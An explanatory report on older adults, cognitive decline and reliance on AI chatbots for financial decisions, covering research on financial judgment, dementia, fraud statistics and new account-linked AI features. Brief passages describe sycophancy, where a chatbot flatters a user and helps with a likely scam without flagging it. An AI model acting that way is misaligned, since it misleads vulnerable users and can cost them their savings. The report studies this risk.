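# Older adults, cognitive decline and reliance on AI for financial decisions

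## What does it mean for an older person to rely on AI for money decisions?

An older person relies on artificial intelligence for money decisions when they act on a chatbot's answers about saving, spending, borrowing or investing. A chatbot, or assistant, is a program that runs on a large language model and answers in ordinary conversation. Studies and laws set the start of older adulthood at either 60 or 65. The subject combines two fields of research that developed separately, one on how ageing and dementia affect financial judgment and the other on how people use advice from machines.

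Suppose a 78-year-old woman lives alone and has $180,000 in a savings account. For two months she has exchanged daily messages with a man from an online gardening group whom she has never met in person. He recommends a cryptocurrency fund that he says has doubled his money. She tells a chatbot that her savings earn very little and that a friend has done well in this fund, and asks whether she should move the money.

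A useful answer depends on facts missing from her message. The friend may be sincerely enthusiastic or may have been made up by a criminal. The woman herself may be as sharp as she was at 50, or she may have begun to lose track of her bills. Depending on which program she opened, the AI may have only her short message, or it may also have her full transaction history and be able to make payments.

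### Ageing, impairment and dementia

Normal cognitive ageing is a gradual slowing of thinking and memory that doesn't disrupt daily life. For example, an older person may take longer to read a bank statement than she used to, but she still reads it correctly. Mild cognitive impairment is measurable decline beyond what is normal for a person's age, though the person remains largely independent in daily life. Dementia is cognitive decline severe enough that the person can no longer manage daily tasks independently. A neurodegenerative disease such as Alzheimer's usually causes it.

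Clinicians have no universally accepted criteria for mild cognitive impairment, according to *Prevalence of cognitive impairment among older adult Palestinians*. Between 8% and 15% of people with the condition progress to dementia each year, while others stay stable or recover.

*Prevalence, risk factors, and racial disparities in probable and possible dementia*, an analysis of a 2023 national survey of Americans on Medicare (the public health insurance that covers nearly everyone from 65), found probable dementia in 7.8% and possible dementia in a further 7.2%. "Possible dementia" is a survey label for weaker signs of impairment and is not the same as a clinical diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. *Characterizing financial risk from out‐of‐pocket expenditures across dementia stages* gave a higher figure for dementia, about 11% of Americans aged 65 and over. Surveys classify people by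 different rules, so a range of roughly 8% to 11% is safer than either number alone. In the higher estimate, 57% of cases were mild, or about 6% of all Americans aged 65 and over. People in that mild group were 79 on average, and many presumably still have their own phone and bank card.

The risk of cognitive impairment rises steeply with age. *Factors associated with mild cognitive impairment and dementia amongst the oldest old* covered 2,555 Germans aged 80 to 100, living at home or in institutions. A screening test suggested that 24.2% had mild cognitive impairment and 18.0% had dementia, while a little under three in five had neither.

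No single estimate of how common mild cognitive impairment is among people over 65 deserves much confidence. *Epidemiology of Cognitive Impairments* reports 3% to 11% in a harmonised set of eleven cohorts, and a median of 19% in community studies of adults aged 50 and over. Much of that gap arises because research teams set different thresholds and tested different groups of people. Some of the estimates also include cognitive difficulties caused by depression or Parkinson's disease.

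A diagnosis alone does not determine whether someone has financial capacity, the ability to manage money and make financial decisions in line with their own interests and values. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* (Ho, Ece and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition and adds that the person should manage independently, with little error or needless loss. The review found 96 different measures in 154 articles. Researchers had used two thirds of the measures only once, so "poor financial judgment" may mean different things in different studies. The review also cites evidence that people with mild cognitive impairment fall for scams more often than their peers, and that missed bills can precede a dementia diagnosis by years. The woman with the savings could therefore be in difficulty with no diagnosis for anyone to act on.

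### Fraud, exploitation and honest mistakes

If she puts the money into the fund and loses it, the kind of harm she has suffered depends on what the friend knew and intended. If the fund doesn't exist and he makes his living by befriending widows and taking their money, he has deliberately deceived her, which is fraud.

Fraud is one form of financial exploitation, which is the wrongful taking or use of a person's money or property by strangers or by people they know. Exploitation doesn't have to involve deception. A nephew who keeps his aunt's bank card to do her shopping and withdraws an extra $200 a week for himself is exploiting her. So is a carer who demands a "loan" in return for helping her bathe.

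But if the friend is real, believes in the fund and loses his own savings too, nobody has wronged her. She made a poor decision in good faith, or perhaps was just unlucky.

These differences determine how other people may respond. A bank can try to stop a fraud, and the police can investigate a carer. But an adult with financial capacity is entitled to speculate with her savings or give them away, and a relative or program that overrides her harms her, even when the override makes financial sense. The cases can look identical in a chat, because a fraud victim describes the plan in the same hopeful words as any other investor. They also overlap, since someone whose judgment has declined makes more honest mistakes and is easier to deceive.

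### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. Developers set the numbers by training the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate well. Current assistants also generate reasoning before they reply, and can search the web. When an assistant has access to a bank account, the account data becomes part of the text the model continues.

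A chatbot can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. For example, Americans must start withdrawing from most traditional retirement accounts at 73. The age was 72 before 2023 and 70½ before 2020, and many web pages still list the old ages, which a chatbot might repeat. A human adviser who was unsure might pause or look it up, and the client would notice. Chatbots often attach warnings to their answers, but a warning that appears with good and bad answers alike does little to help the reader tell them apart.

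Sycophancy is a separate fault in which a model tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It arises partly because people who rate answers during training tend to like agreement. The woman might ask "Is this fund a scam?" or she might write "My friend has doubled his money and I'm so excited to join him, how do I get started?" A sycophantic reply to the second message might contain no false statements. It could praise her for taking charge of her finances and explain how to open a cryptocurrency account, but leave out the most important question, whether she has ever met this man.

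### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person says they believe about a source. Reliance is how far they act on it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to watch a decision. One common method records a person's answer before and after the advice and computes the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

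If the woman first planned to invest $40,000 and the chatbot suggested $10,000, it advised a cut of $30,000. If she then invests $16,000, she has made a cut of $24,000, and the weight is 24,000 ÷ 30,000, or 0.8. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had followed it exactly.

People may rely on AI more or less than they say they trust it. A retired accountant may say in a survey that he wouldn't trust a chatbot with money, then copy its figure onto a tax form when the deadline is close. His neighbour may say she trusts the same chatbot but still ring her daughter before every financial decision. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence about who is at risk of losing money.

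High reliance isn't bad in itself. The formula doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and a person who closely follows sound advice benefits from it. People also have good reason to use outside aids to reduce mental effort, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Examples include writing a shopping list and asking a chatbot to total last month's spending. As a person's memory declines, offloading probably becomes more useful to them, while its results become harder for them to check. This is inferred from what impairment is, not from measurements of impaired people using chatbots.

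### What assistants can now do with money

For most of their history, chatbots had only the financial figures that users typed in. That changed for ChatGPT on 15 May 2026, when OpenAI let Pro subscribers in the United States link their financial accounts. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* quotes the banking analyst Dylan Lerner as saying that the "friction has largely disappeared" now that users no longer have to give details of every dollar to get a tailored answer.

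ChatGPT connects to financial accounts through Plaid, a company that passes account data to other firms' apps with the customer's consent. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the connection covers more than 12,000 institutions and lets ChatGPT read balances, transactions, investments and debts. ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. It also cannot move money, pay bills, trade or file taxes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

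OpenAI extended the feature to its cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Free and Go users in the United States got it on 2 October, according to OpenAI's *Julkaisutiedot* (2026), the Finnish edition of its release notes. In under five months, account-linked answers went from being limited to the top subscription to being available to anyone in the country with a free login. Users can now also connect their credit reports, according to an OpenAI help page.

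In an OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT was asked for a plan to save a little more. Without account access, it offered general tips, such as selling unused electronics. With access, it worked from about $1,620 of spending on dining and drinks since February and proposed a cap of $450 a month. That is real help for a person who can no longer comfortably add up a statement. ChatGPT can also store what users tell it about their money as "financial memories" and use them in later conversations. If a user mistakenly told it that her friend's fund was safe, that belief could presumably persist in the same way.

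OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. It doesn't break that figure down by age or cognitive state, so any estimate of how many belong to the populations in the dementia surveys is a guess.

OpenAI also wants users to act on the answers through partner companies. In its example, a user gets a credit card recommendation, sees the odds of approval and completes an application without leaving the chat. Intuit already has apps inside ChatGPT that estimate a tax refund and book a session with a tax expert. Applying for credit moves no money out of an account, but it can give the applicant a new way to get into debt.

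OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a way for agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks) to pay by card, at first for US Pro subscribers only. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) quotes OpenAI's forecast that users will in time delegate purchases entirely, within limits on amount, category or period. By 2 December, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI had opened its "dots" agents to Plus subscribers in supported regions.

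ChatGPT can now spend money, although its finance feature still cannot move it. The fingerprint check protects well against a thief with a stolen password, but much less well for the woman of 78. It confirms that she approved the payment, but can't show whether she understood it or whether someone was coaching her on the phone.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents in late September to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A customer can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or set a standing instruction for the agent to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Each agent has a dedicated account, and customers can cap how much it trades at a time. They can also choose to require their approval before a transaction, whereas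 OpenAI's wallet always requires it. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents. Robinhood likens its agents' suggestions to asking the internet or a friend, which is little reassurance for someone whose friend is steering them into bad financial decisions.

### Four routes to a gain or a loss

Older people most commonly use AI in their finances for help with a hard task. An older woman might ask a chatbot to explain a pension letter, find a forgotten subscription or list questions for an adviser. She may also consult no one else about an investment, and fraudsters benefit from that secrecy. A reply that pointed out the signs of fraud (an online friend she has never met, a cryptocurrency investment, large gains) could keep her from losing all her savings.

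Wrong advice is the opposite case because the error starts with the program. It gets a tax rule or a withdrawal age wrong, or gives a correct general rule that does not fit her circumstances, and she acts on the advice. Better models and fuller account data should reduce these errors.

When a chatbot agrees with a bad plan, the error starts with the user or with whoever suggested the plan to her. Making the model more knowledgeable only partly solves this problem, because a model that can list the signs of an investment scam when asked may still help her open the account. Cognitive impairment could make the problem worse, since a person who has trouble judging a plan needs outside objections more.

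Finally, fraudsters can use AI themselves. The man in the gardening group may be a language model that keeps up hundreds of affectionate conversations at once, or a person who uses one to write flawless English. The voice on the phone may also be synthetic. This kind of fraud does not depend on her trusting or relying on chatbots, and it reaches older people who have never used one.

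## How does financial judgment change with age and early cognitive decline?

Ageing weakens some of the mental abilities used in financial decisions and leaves others intact, so an older person may handle familiar money tasks well but struggle with new ones. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence (memory, processing speed, reasoning and learning new rules) from crystallised intelligence (knowledge and experience built up over a lifetime).

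Fluid ability starts to fall early. *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) summarises test results in which the average adult's fluid ability drops by about one percentile of the adult population for each year of age after 20. Scores on vocabulary and other tests of knowledge keep rising into middle age.

Most such results are cross-sectional, meaning they compare people of different ages at one time. This can exaggerate the effect of ageing, because earlier generations had less schooling (a cohort effect). It can also hide decline, because the most impaired people drop out of surveys. Agarwal and colleagues therefore followed the same people through repeated rounds of the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of people over 50. People recalled 6.2 words from a list of ten at age 51, but only 3.0 at age 90. This decline was steeper than a comparison of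 age groups suggested, so dropout probably hid more decline in that comparison than cohort effects added.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a simple model of how the two kinds of ability combine:

performance at a given age = fluid ability + experience

Fluid ability falls steadily with age, while experience grows quickly at first and then more slowly, since people learn less from a tenth mortgage than from their first. Performance peaks at the age when the yearly gain from experience equals the yearly loss from declining fluid ability. The peak should come later for tasks that depend more on experience.

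### A choice between two annuities

An annuity pays an income for life in return for a lump sum. Suppose a 70-year-old retired shop manager has $100,000 and quotes for two annuities. One pays $640 a month. The other starts at $500 a month and rises by 3% a year. The rising payment doesn't pass $640 until he is 79, and the total it has paid him doesn't catch up with the level annuity's total until he is 87.

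To work this out, he has to apply a percentage repeatedly while keeping track of two totals. This depends on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Slower processing matters little when he can take his time at home, but it can matter a lot if a salesperson says the offer closes at five o'clock. And if one contract has an unfamiliar rule, such as a penalty for cancelling early, he must learn the rule and then remember to apply it.

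Experience helps with other parts of the choice. He saw what inflation did to his mother's fixed pension. He knows how long people in his family tend to live, what he spends on heating, and that salespeople often earn commission. A 30-year-old might do the arithmetic faster but still choose badly because they don't know what living expenses are like at 85.

Experience can also mislead older adults. Someone who has spent 50 years picking the savings account with the highest rate may pick the annuity with the highest first payment out of habit.

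### The age at which borrowers make the fewest mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues tested their model on ten kinds of credit, using records of American borrowers with good credit histories. After adjusting for income and credit risk, they found that younger and older borrowers paid more in interest and fees than middle-aged ones. On average across the ten kinds of credit, performance was best at about age 53.

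| Product | Age of best performance | Extra yearly cost at 25, compared with 50 | Extra yearly cost at 75, compared with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity line of credit | 53 | $296 | $265 |
| Home equity loan | 56 | $284 | $146 |
| Mortgage | 56 | $25 | $62 |
| Card balance transfer | 46 | $37 | $13 |
| Card late fees | 52 | $8 | $8 |
| Small business card | 62 | $3 | $2 |

The balance transfer was the task that came closest to a pure reasoning puzzle. A card company offered a low rate on debt moved from another card, but it put repayments towards that debt first, so new purchases built up interest at a high rate. The best strategy was to move the debt and buy nothing with the new card. About a third of customers did this at once, and slightly more than a third never worked it out during the offer. Performance peaked at age 46, the youngest peak of the ten, which fits the model because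 the offers were new and experience helped little.

Older borrowers paid more for home equity loans, which are secured on the borrower's house, mostly because of a single mistake. The lender asked borrowers to estimate what their house was worth. A wrong estimate could put the loan in a different price band, which raised the interest rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Borrowers aged 70 were 16 percentage points more likely to make this mistake than borrowers aged 50. Among borrowers who didn't make it, the gap in interest rates between the two ages shrank from 0.36 percentage points to 0.08. This is evidence that the lender didn't simply charge older people more.

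These results are less alarming for older people than the average peak age of 53 suggests. On nine of the ten products, 75-year-olds paid no more than 25-year-olds, and most of the differences were a few dollars a year. The borrowers' cognitive state was unknown, but Agarwal and colleagues think the sample probably included nobody with acute dementia, so the costs could be much larger for impaired people.

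Cohort effects might explain part of the rise in costs after 53, but they don't easily explain why borrowers improve between 20 and 50. Agarwal and colleagues also found the same U-shape in car loan and credit card data from ten years earlier. Effort is a better rival explanation for some of the extra cost. In a separate 2007 survey, 46% of borrowers aged 75 and over said they didn't shop around for credit at all, compared with 15% of those under 35. Older people may shop less because comparing loans has become harder for them, or because they prefer to spend their time on other things. They do shop well for familiar goods, and Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that retirees pay less for food.

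### Knowledge falls while confidence holds

Financial literacy is knowledge of the basic concepts behind money decisions, such as how interest and insurance work. *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (Finke, Howe and Huston, 2016) tested this knowledge in a large sample of Americans aged 60 and over. Scores fell at a steady rate with age, but people's confidence in their financial decisions didn't fall.

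Finke and his co-authors looked for cohort effects by comparing subgroups. If older people scored badly because fewer of them had gone to college or owned shares, scores should have declined much less with age among college graduates and shareholders. They found nearly the same rate of decline in both groups. This makes a cohort explanation less likely, though testing the same people twice would rule one out more firmly.

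The speed of the decline is less clear. According to Financial Advisor, the researchers surveyed about 3,850 people and found a loss of about 1% a year. According to a press release on Newswise, average scores fell by half between ages 65 and 85. Losing 1% of the score each year would lower it by less than a fifth over those 20 years. The two accounts agree only if the 1% means one point on a 100-point scale and the average score at 65 was about 40.

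Later studies that retested the same people found change in the same direction. *Objective sleep characteristics and longitudinal change in financial and health literacy* (2026) cites several in which combined financial and health literacy declined with age, though at rates that varied widely between people. A brief from the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, describes a rival view that financial knowledge survives into old age and may protect people whose other abilities are declining.

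Many older adults also remain stable even when average scores fall. *Cognitive Function and Health Literacy Decline in a Cohort of Aging English Adults* followed 5,256 people aged 52 and over and retested their health literacy, the ability to understand written medical information. Scores stayed the same for 62% of them, improved for 18% and fell for 20%. Even among people who were 80 or over at the start, only 38% got worse. Financial literacy may change differently, but this result is a good reason not to assume that any particular 80-year-old has declined.

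### Missed payments before a dementia diagnosis

The missed bills that can precede a dementia diagnosis leave traces in people's credit records.

Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, linked credit reports to the Medicare records of 81,364 people who lived alone. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who would develop dementia missed payments, compared with 7.3% of similar people who wouldn't, according to Physician's Weekly. The difference of 0.4 percentage points was very small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.70). From two and a half years before diagnosis, people who would develop dementia were also slightly more likely to have a subprime credit score, one low enough to make borrowing expensive.

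Researchers at Georgetown University and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York then put the same question to a sample 30 times as large. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, followed 2.4 million Americans aged 65 and over between 2000 and 2017, including 477,324 who received a dementia diagnosis. They matched credit and medical records by Social Security number, whereas Nicholas and colleagues had to match them on household characteristics, which produces more errors. In simplified form, their model was:

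credit outcome = the person's usual level + conditions in their state that quarter + age, household and health + effect of being *k* quarters from diagnosis

The first term compares each person with their own past, so a lifelong habit of paying late can't produce the effect. The last term, the one of interest, was above zero for late payments in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis. The baseline share of people with a payment at least 30 days late was 7.6%. The share was 0.5 percentage points higher five years before diagnosis, 1.0 points higher two years before, and 1.5 to 2.2 points higher in the final year.

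People began missing credit card payments about six years before diagnosis, but mortgage payments only about three years before. Gresenz and colleagues suggest that card problems started earlier partly because automatic payment is less common for cards than for mortgages. Even people who pay their cards automatically may fail to set up the payment again after the bank replaces a card. People also used more of their available credit as diagnosis approached, so some had probably changed how they spent as well as forgetting bills.

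Living with someone of a similar age gave only partial protection. Two years before diagnosis, credit scores had dropped by 4.1 points for single people and 2.2 points for those in couples. The drop was about twice as large for Black Americans as for white Americans, which Gresenz and colleagues attribute partly to later diagnosis. When a doctor takes longer to spot the disease, it is more advanced at any given time before diagnosis.

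Any illness might disrupt people's finances, so both teams ran the same analysis on other conditions. *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020) reported no similar pattern before other acute and chronic conditions. Gresenz and colleagues found none before cancer, hip fracture or arthritis, but they found a much weaker effect before a glaucoma diagnosis, perhaps because people losing their sight have trouble reading bills.

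The two studies' findings on education differ. According to the University of Michigan's *Older adults with dementia exhibit financial "symptoms" up to six years before diagnosis*, Nicholas and colleagues found that people with less education began missing payments seven years before diagnosis, while those with more education began only two and a half years before. Gresenz and colleagues found almost no difference in timing between less and more educated areas. Their result deserves more weight because the earlier study's smaller sample could easily have missed a small early effect. They also found effects on single people two to three times as large as those in the earlier study.

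The size of the effect is still uncertain, since the estimate changed between two versions of the same research. Gresenz and colleagues estimated in their 2024 working paper that mortgage delinquency was 17% above baseline one year before diagnosis, but in the 2025 article they estimated 35%.

A missed payment is not a useful sign of dementia in any one person. Even in the year before diagnosis, about nine in ten people in the larger study had no late payment. In the whole sample, people were behind on a payment about 8% of the time, and most of them never received a dementia diagnosis. Any program that tried to spot decline from a user's chats would face the same problem of false alarms.

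### Why people don't notice their own decline

*Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* (Mazzonna and Peracchi, 2024) compared what people believed about their memory with how they did on a test. The data came from the Health and Retirement Study from 1998 to 2014 and covered 16,270 people aged 50 to 80 who handled their household's money. At each interview, about two years apart, people first said whether their memory was better, the same or worse than last time, then tried to recall a list of words.

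Mazzonna and Peracchi counted a fall of 20% or more in the word score as a severe memory loss. Only 23% of people with such a loss said their memory was worse, compared with nearly 20% of people without one. The rest of those with a severe loss said their memory was the same or better. People's opinions of their own memory were therefore almost useless as a guide to how their score had changed.

That 77% probably overstates the lack of awareness. A typical severe loss was a drop of about four words from a score of nearly 12 out of 20, and a bad night's sleep can cause a drop that large. About 60% of the sample had at least one severe loss, at an average age of 67, so that label covers many people with no disease. Some of the people Mazzonna and Peracchi call unaware may have been right that nothing had changed.

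But the falls predicted what happened to people's money, so they weren't only noise. People who had a severe decline and didn't report it were more likely to lose a lot of wealth than those who noticed their decline or had none. The losses were mainly among the wealthiest quarter, averaged about 10% of their financial assets, and were much larger among those who had been active in the stock market. The unaware group also started with better health and better memories, which may be why they still trusted themselves. The data don't show whether the losses came from bad investments or scams.

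Money troubles might also damage memory. *For Older Adults, a Drop in Financial Well-Being Takes a Toll on Memory* (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health) describes a 2026 study in which people whose finances got significantly worse had extra memory decline equal to about five months of ageing a year. The study covered 7,676 adults aged 50 and over (HealthDay, 2026). Mazzonna and Peracchi tested for this effect by isolating changes in wealth that came only from the stock market, and found that these did not change people's chance of a severe memory loss. Money and memory may well affect each other over a decade, but this effect seems unlikely to explain the losses of the unaware group.

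Mazzonna and Peracchi use an economic model to explain why awareness of cognitive decline matters so much. In their model, an investor can put effort into seeking higher returns or accept a basic return for no effort. After cognitive decline, the more actively the person invests, the worse they do. An investor who is aware of the decline should therefore stop picking shares and take the basic return, but one who is unaware keeps investing actively and earns less than the basic return.

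There are several plausible reasons why a person might not notice their financial judgment declining. The change is slow, and they would have to detect it using the same judgment that is in decline. Financial mistakes also take a long time to show up, and when they do, it's easy to blame the market or the bank. A person with memory loss may also forget the mistakes themselves, such as missed bills.

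This weakens the common advice to check a chatbot's answer yourself. Suppose the retired shop manager asks about his two annuities, and the chatbot tells him the rising one will have paid more in total by the time he is 79. The answer is wrong because it uses the monthly payment instead of the running total, which doesn't catch up until he is 87. To find the error, he'd have to do the calculation he went to the chatbot to avoid. He may show the answer to his daughter if he knows he has become bad with figures. If he believes he is as sharp as ever, he'll probably find it reasonable and sign.

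So a warning to double-check helps most when people can still check and know when they need to. Mazzonna and Peracchi didn't study chatbots, and they left out people over 80 and anyone who needed a relative to answer for them. Applying their results to impaired people who use AI is an inference, though I expect the problem to be worse in that group.

### How researchers measure financial capacity

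Tests of financial capacity vary widely in what they measure. The most common in the review by Ho and colleagues was the Iowa Gambling Task, a computer game in which players choose between options with large wins and larger penalties and options where both are small. About two thirds of the studies that used it involved psychiatric disorders or addictions. The Legal Capacity for Property Law Transactions Assessment Scale is closer to daily life. People taking it count money, pay bills, read a bank statement and describe what they own. All 19 studies that used it included people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. In another common test, people choose mutual funds from tables of information.

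The same person could do well on one of these and badly on another. A retired stockbroker with early Alzheimer's disease might pick the right fund but not know which bills she has paid. Someone else might run a household well but fail the fund questions because he has never heard of a mutual fund.

Ho and colleagues give no figures for how closely the tests agree with each other. In 98.5% of cases, the articles in the review did not report test–retest reliability, which is how similar a person's scores are when they take the same test again. Without it, a clinician can't tell whether a lower score this year means decline or an off day.

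Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure when they assess financial capability. In *Conceptualisation of financial capability in adults with acquired cognitive impairment*, Swan, Patterson and colleagues (2025) found 15 models in 21 papers, with inconsistent terms. One influential model began with 14 tasks in six areas, such as handling cash and using a chequebook. Its developers later expanded it to 18 tasks in nine areas, including investment decisions.

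Better-tested measures exist for judgment in general. Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues (2026), in *Practical judgment in aging*, gave 93 people aged 60 and over a test that describes everyday problems and asks what they would do. Its test–retest reliability is 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The 30 people with mild cognitive impairment scored worse than the 30 with no impairment, and relatives and friends who knew them well also rated their judgment as worse. The study provides direct evidence from impaired people, but only three of the test's 15 questions concern money. The impaired group was also about five years older on average, which may explain some of the difference.

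The ratings suggest that other people can sometimes see a decline that the person can't. However, the study included only people who had been in contact with the same person at least weekly for two years, and many isolated older people have nobody like that.

Someone who can no longer compare two annuities alone might do it well with a good chatbot. A low score on these unaided tests doesn't show how that person would manage with a chatbot's help, or whether they would notice if its advice was wrong.

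## Who loses money to fraud and exploitation in later life?

Older Americans report losing more money to fraud than any other age group, although they seem to fall victim less often than younger adults. Most of the losses come from a small number of people who lose a large part of their savings.

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and reported losses of $7.75 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*.

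| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

Roughly 80 million Americans are aged 60 and over, about twice as many as are in their 40s, yet they filed only a fifth more complaints than people in their 40s did. The average loss rises steadily with age, partly because older people have more money to lose.

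Older people's losses rose by 59% in 2025, from about $4.9 billion, while their complaints rose by 37%. Many news outlets, including HSToday in *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, mistakenly wrote that losses rose by 37%. The mistake is easy to make because people over 60 also accounted for 37% of all losses that year, as CyberScoop reported.

Complaints and losses grew for different reasons. Complaints about phishing and spoofing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender) doubled to 48,064, which accounts for nearly half of the rise in complaints, but the average loss was only about $1,600. Investment fraud accounts for nearly three fifths of the rise in losses. Older people filed only 16,926 complaints about it, but they lost an average of about $208,000 per complaint.

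Most of the investment losses involved cryptocurrency. In the typical fraud the FBI describes, a stranger makes contact by text, social media or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim puts money into a fake trading platform, which shows rising profits, and the criminals may offer loans so the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Some victims then pay a second criminal who promises to get the money back.

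The 78-year-old woman whose gardening friend recommends a cryptocurrency fund may be at the start of this sequence. If she put in $5,000 and saw $9,000 on the screen a month later, she would seem to have good evidence for investing the rest of her money, and someone with excellent judgment could make the same mistake.

### Fewer losses, but larger ones

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database of complaints. People aged 60 and over told the agency they had lost more than $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Only about 123,000 of their 469,597 fraud reports mentioned a loss.

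In the FTC's data for 2024, older adults reported losing money at a lower rate than younger adults. Older people may be better at avoiding a loss, or they may be more willing to report an attempt that failed. Reporting more failed attempts would lower the share of their reports that involve a loss, even if they were no safer.

When older people do lose money, they typically lose more than younger people. According to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, the median reported loss in 2024 was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s. *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (Money Talks News, 2026) puts the 2025 median at about $900 for people aged 60 and over, and $2,000 for those aged 80 and over.

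Half of the older people who reported a loss lost $900 or less, but 6,769 reported losing more than $100,000, up from 1,136 in 2020. That group made up 6% of the older people who reported a loss and lost 70% of the money, an average of roughly $310,000 each.

The type of fraud also varies with age. According to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, older adults were about four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to a tech support scam, in which a caller claims to have found a problem with the victim's computer. They were 48% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam, but less likely to report one to online shopping fraud.

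The FBI's total for older people is more than twice the FTC's, and missing ages probably explain much of the gap. Fewer than half of the fraud reports to the FTC give the person's age, so its $3 billion total for older people leaves out every older victim who did not give their age. Only about 16% of online fraud complaints to the FBI lack an age. The totals for victims of all ages are much closer, at $16 billion for the FTC and $20.9 billion for the FBI.

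Both databases leave out people who never file a complaint. The FTC estimates that fraud, including unreported fraud, cost older adults between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. If the low figure is right, victims reported about 23% of the money they lost; if the high figure is right, they reported less than 3%. The range is so wide because the FTC doesn't know how often people report large losses, which make up most of the money lost. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the true cost is several times the reported cost, but the exact multiple is very uncertain.

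Neither agency breaks these losses down by cognitive state. A person with memory problems may not realise they have been cheated, or may forget that it happened. Complaints therefore probably understate losses most for people with cognitive impairment, though this is an inference.

### Can a questionnaire predict who will be a victim?

Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach people who never complained. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) used the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that asked people whether they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years. In 2008, 5.0% of 6,920 people said yes, compared with 10.2% of 4,380 people in 2022.

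Fraud probably became more common, but the survey can't show by how much. Its question doesn't define fraud, so some people may have counted attempts in which they lost no money, and criminals now make far more attempts.

Leguizamon and colleagues also tested whether a short questionnaire could predict fraud. In 2018, some survey participants answered six questions about their awareness of their finances and their psychological vulnerability about money. Scores ranged from 6 to 18, with higher scores meaning greater vulnerability. The researchers then checked which of 304 people reported a new fraud in 2022. The odds of reporting one were 1.62 times as high for each extra point (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.15).

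| Score in 2018 | People | Reported fraud in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 103 | 2 (1.9%) |
| 8–9 | 105 | 5 (4.8%) |
| 10–17 | 96 | 12 (12.5%) |

A bank that treated every customer in the highest group as at risk would have identified 12 of the 19 victims, but it would also have flagged 84 people who reported no fraud.

Age, sex, race, education and income didn't predict fraud in this sample, but a study with only 19 victims can easily miss a real effect. The participants' average age was 62, so the result also may not hold for people in their 80s.

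### Memory, genes and suspicious emails

Fraud victims can't easily tell researchers how good their memory was on the day they were deceived. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, avoided this problem by sending simulated phishing emails themselves. Over 30 days, they sent 60 to each of 182 adults aged 18 to 90, without telling them which emails were part of the study, and recorded who opened the emails, clicked on the links and typed in information. In a separate test, the same people rated how suspicious 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones looked.

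Older people did worse on both tests, even after the researchers adjusted for education, income and computer knowledge. Results from earlier laboratory studies were mixed. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one in which older people were better at spotting phishing emails and another in which young adults gave away more information to fake websites. In experiments where researchers send emails to people's own inboxes, older people have consistently been more vulnerable. These experiments deserve more weight because the participants don't know to be on guard.

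The study also tested for APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. About a quarter of participants carried it. Carriers who were both older and had poorer working memory were especially likely to fall for phishing, but the combination made no detectable difference among non-carriers. Other mental abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, didn't predict the results in either group.

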